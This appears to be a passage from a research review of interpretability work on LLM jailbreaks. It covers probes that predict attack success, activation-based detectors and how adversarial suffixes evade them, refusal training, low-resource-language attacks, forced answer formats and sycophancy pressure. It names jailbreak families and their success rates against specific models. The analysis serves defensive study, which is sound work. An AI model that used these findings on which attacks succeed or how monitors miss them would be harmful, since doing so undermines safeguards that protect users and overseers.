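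In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) compared attribution graphs for 30 adversarial prompts on Llama 2 7B with graphs for harmless prompts. Four of the adversarial prompts succeeded and 26 failed. Success correlated with how much the main paths through the graph changed (r = 0.46), but not clearly with three other measures, including the number of suppressed features. Some of the change in paths reflects a change of subject, because the comparison prompts were unrelated harmless requests rather than the same harmful requests without the jailbreak. Removing the three most important features stopped none of the four successful attacks.

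### Predicting which prompts will work

A probe can predict success on familiar families without having learned why any prompt succeeds. Suppose a researcher trains one on 100 fictional framings, of which 85 succeed, and 100 encoded requests, of which 15 succeed. The probe learns only to tell the two families apart:

| Test prompts | How many succeed | The probe's prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
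| Fictional framings | 85 of 100 | All succeed | 85% |
| Encoded requests | 15 of 100 | All fail | 85% |
| A new family that resembles encoded requests | 70 of 100 | All fail | 30% |

The probe's AUROC is 0.85 on the two familiar families together, but 0.5 within each family, because the probe gives every prompt in a family the same score. On the new family, the probe's accuracy is below 50%.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) found that probes generally predicted jailbreak success better for attack methods included in their training than for methods left out. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained the probes on activations at the last token of the prompt. When training included every method, accuracy was above 80% in three of five models and at least 70% in the others. They then held out each of the ten most successful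 methods in turn. Accuracy on the held-out method often fell below chance, and the mean was typically under 70%. The probes transferred consistently better only in a Mistral model without explicit safety training.

The researchers conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of prompts. That may be right, but probes that had learned only to recognize the methods would fail in the same way. Using the probes to steer the models' activations changed how often the models complied, which is better evidence that the probes had found something relevant. Nonlinear probes worked better for this than linear ones.

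Another of Ball and colleagues' results suggests that jailbreaks share a mechanism. They averaged the change in activations that each type of jailbreak produces, then subtracted this vector while the model processed successful jailbreaks of other types. On average, at most 14% still succeeded, compared with 57 to 71% after subtracting a random vector. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the previous result, because the vectors mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. As with refusal directions, that is probably enough for strong steering to restore a refusal, but it might not be enough to rank prompts from an unfamiliar family.

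### Lower harm readings among successful jailbreaks

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harm score predicts which jailbreaks succeed. They trained a score on attention patterns to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then took 100 requests of each kind, put each into a jailbreak template from one of five families, and recorded whether Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply.

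The templates raised the rate of harmful replies to harmful requests from 5% to 27%. The 27 jailbreaks that succeeded tended to have lower harm scores than the 73 that failed, so the score predicted success with an AUROC of 0.220, far below the chance level of 0.5. The researchers also tried the score as a filter. At a cut-off that blocked about 6% of harmless prompts, the filter stopped 42% of the failed jailbreaks but only 15% of the successful ones.

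An AUROC of 0.220 is a serious fault in a filter, but it is roughly what harm recognition predicts. If represented harm drives refusal, the jailbreaks that the model represents as least harmful should be the ones that succeed. When lower harm scores are used to predict success, the AUROC is 1 − 0.220 = 0.780. This direction follows from the hypothesis, so choosing it didn't require seeing the outcomes.

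Overall, the reversed harm score did no better than a predictor that uses the success rate of each jailbreak family, which reached about 0.77. The score does contain some information beyond family, since its reversed AUROC was 0.667 after the researchers removed average differences between families. On a more varied set of 350 jailbreaks from a public collection, the reversed score reached 0.641, while a classifier trained only on the words reached 0.651. On Mistral, the harm score hardly predicted success in either direction.

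A reading based on refusal words ranked the prompts the same way as the harm score. A low harm score might therefore mean only that the refusal signal was weak, whatever had weakened it. The result is consistent with harm recognition as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out the other causes.

Luo and colleagues did much better when they trained a predictor directly on outcomes, using the same attention patterns:

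| Test | AUROC of the outcome-trained predictor |
|---|---|
| Jailbroken harmful requests, new requests | 0.930 |
| Jailbroken harmful requests, new family of template | 0.875 |
| More varied jailbreaks from a public collection | 0.725 |

So the model's internal activity before it replies contains information about whether a jailbreak will succeed, and some of that information carries over to new templates. This is the best evidence so far that internal activity can predict which prompts will work. It doesn't overturn the earlier failures to transfer, because all five families were templates, while the 2024 study covered a wider range of methods. Three of the five families also had only two successes each, which leaves little data for testing predictions on a held-out family.

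### Detecting a jailbreak

A detector only has to tell jailbreak attempts from ordinary prompts, which is easier than predicting which attempts will succeed. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that the two kinds of prompt can be reliably separated in early layers. However, its training and test jailbreaks come from the same original collection, and the separation may depend largely on wording and format, as with other probes that succeed in early layers.

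*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal activity against twelve families of jailbreak. The main detector compares each prompt's activity, layer by layer, with a reference set of harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama 3 8B, this detector had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family of adversarial suffixes, but it caught only 0.2% of that family at a cut-off meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts.

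The two figures are compatible. If every jailbreak in a family scores above 92% of harmless prompts and below the other 8%, the AUROC is 0.92. A cut-off that flags only the top 5% of harmless prompts then catches none of the jailbreaks. When the cut-off flagged 1% of harmless prompts, no internal detector caught more than 42% of jailbreaks, averaged over the families.

The suffixes themselves seem to defeat this detector. When the researchers attached them to 850 different harmful requests, the detector caught 0.7% on Llama 3, compared with 97% of the same requests without the suffix. A much simpler check, which looks only for improbable text, caught every prompt in the original suffix family for three of the four models.

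Detection also depends on which jailbreak families the reference set contains. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the set's harmful examples with prompts shaped like those in the suffix family, detection of that family on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the average for the other families from 47% to 10%. Good results on known families are therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch a new one. These figures also cover all jailbreak attempts rather than only successful ones, so a detector could score well by catching attempts the model would have refused anyway.

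A monitor can also take readings while the model is replying. *HARC* reports that harm readings recovered during generation for persona framing and rewriting, and partly for code disguise. The researchers took each jailbreak family's reading at the token where its signal peaked, so the recovery looks stronger than it would with a monitor that can't identify that token in advance. By then the reply contains harmful text, so the reading may show only that the model represents what it is writing, not that it recognized the danger in the request.

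### Training harm recognition and refusal to go together

If some jailbreaks work because the model represents harm but doesn't refuse, strengthening the link between harmfulness and refusal should stop them. *HARC* tests this by fine-tuning models so that the harmfulness and refusal directions are both active on harmful prompts and neither is active on harmless ones. The training covers the prompt and the first 32 tokens of the reply, and it includes ordinary refusals as examples.

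The account makes a distinctive prediction. Coupling should help most where at least one of the two readings survives the jailbreak, and least for code disguise, where neither does. These are the results on Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary refusal training on the same data for comparison:

| Share of jailbreaks that succeed | Before | After ordinary refusal training | After coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
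| Repeated rewriting | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Code disguise | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |

Code disguise did benefit least, on Qwen2.5-7B as well. But it was also the exception after ordinary refusal training, which doesn't use the two directions. It may be hard to learn from training data that contains few requests disguised as code. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies cut its success rate on Llama to 15.7%, but also made over-refusal much more common. So a missing harm reading didn't make code disguise impossible to train against.

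The test of the prediction is also small. The researchers located three families of jailbreaks by their internal readings and measured robustness against four, but only rewriting and code disguise are in both groups. They didn't measure robustness against persona framing, which best fits the idea that a model can recognize harm and still not refuse.

Coupling has a clearer advantage in reducing over-refusal. It lowered refusals of XSTest's safe prompts on Llama from 10.9% to 3.5%, while ordinary refusal training raised them to 23.9%. This fits the idea that tying refusal to represented harm makes a model less dependent on surface cues, but the training also penalized both readings on harmless prompts, which could itself have reduced refusals. The method was not tested against attacks designed with knowledge of it, and someone with access to the model's weights could undo it with about 160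 harmful examples.

### Other languages

Translation changes a request's words but not its meaning, so it should defeat refusals that rest on English surface cues. It can also hide the harm from a model that understands the language poorly. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tried to distinguish these two effects with 385 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests in 18 languages. On Llama-3.1-8B, translated harmful requests avoided refusal about 8% of the time in high-resource languages and more than 70% of the time in the two lower-resource groups.

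Probes could still separate harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of at least 0.85 in all but the lowest-resource languages. The paper concludes that the model often represents the harm with only a small component along the English refusal direction, which isn't enough to trigger refusal. In some of the lowest-resource languages, the probes performed close to chance, which suggests that the harm signal was lost earlier.

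They trained a separate probe for each language, though. Each harmless request was a harmful one with the harmful phrase replaced, so a probe could have learned the words that differ. They also counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. A model that barely understands a language may neither refuse nor help. That would fit the large gap between scoring methods that Nguyen and colleagues found for this family.

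The success of jailbreaks that translate or respell a request was fairly predictable without measuring the model's internals. The amount of training text in a language predicted much of how well translation into it worked, and the language's usual script predicted much of how well respelling in another alphabet worked. To improve on these predictions, an internal diagnosis would have to forecast the exceptions.

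### Answer formats and social pressure

A forced answer format seems to work by increasing the model's tendency to answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares open-ended and multiple-choice versions of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions it usually refused in open-ended form.

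The activity at the end of the prompt differed accordingly. For the questions the model usually refused, its cosine with the refusal direction was about 0.11 in the open-ended version and 0.04 in the multiple-choice version, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The cosine rose with the refusal rate among open-ended questions but not among multiple-choice versions of the same questions, so a reading from one format wouldn't have predicted the result in the other.

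To test the cause, the researchers disabled ten attention heads in Llama that promote the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a token that often opens refusals rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. These results are good evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing in Llama, though the model still usually answered. The evidence from Qwen3-8B is much weaker.

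Social pressure might work similarly, if sycophancy makes models comply. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested this on three Qwen3.5 models. They fine-tuned the models on flattering answers. In some runs, they artificially supplied a sycophancy feature during training to reduce how much sycophancy the weights learned, then removed the feature before testing.

In the largest model, this reduced sycophancy by 62.0% compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers, but raised refusal of plain harmful requests by only 2.1%. In the smallest model, refusal of these requests fell. Random features sometimes did as well or better. Diagnosing sycophancy as the reason for harmful compliance would have led to the wrong forecast for plain requests.

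The results fit the forecast better when the user pressed the model to comply. Fine-tuning on flattering answers had weakened refusal under pressure, and the best version of the intervention recovered about 95% of that loss in the largest model. The researchers selected the versions that showed this recovery, so the result may be less reliable than it looks. They didn't measure whether the model recognized harm, and they say "the model knows the request is harmful but wants to please" remains a hypothesis.

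### Which model is more vulnerable

Comparing models doesn't require access to their activations. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) predicted the vulnerability of 79 models from their replies to a small sample of 2,622 test prompts. For each model, the method finds others that reply similarly and combines their known jailbreak success rates with the model's own results on the sample.

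With 50 prompts, the method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. At that sample size, it gave most of the weight to the model's own results, so comparing the model with others helped mainly when the sample was smaller. Harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful prompts for placing a model near similar ones.

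This is a hard baseline for an internal diagnosis to beat. But the sampled prompts and the full test came from the same collection, so the result doesn't show that a few replies can predict vulnerability to a new family.

Comparisons between models also have to account for the system prompt. When Arditi and colleagues edited models' weights to remove the refusal direction, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without one. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 79.2% and 74.8%. The edited Llama was therefore much safer than the edited Qwen with the default system prompts, but slightly more vulnerable without them.

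An internal diagnosis would be most useful when two models refuse the same plain requests for different reasons, because their replies would look alike. The two copies trained to refuse for known reasons, suggested earlier as a test of diagnostic methods, would make such a pair. A tester who didn't know which copy was which would examine their activations, predict how each would respond to rewording, role changes and disguise, and only then run the jailbreaks.
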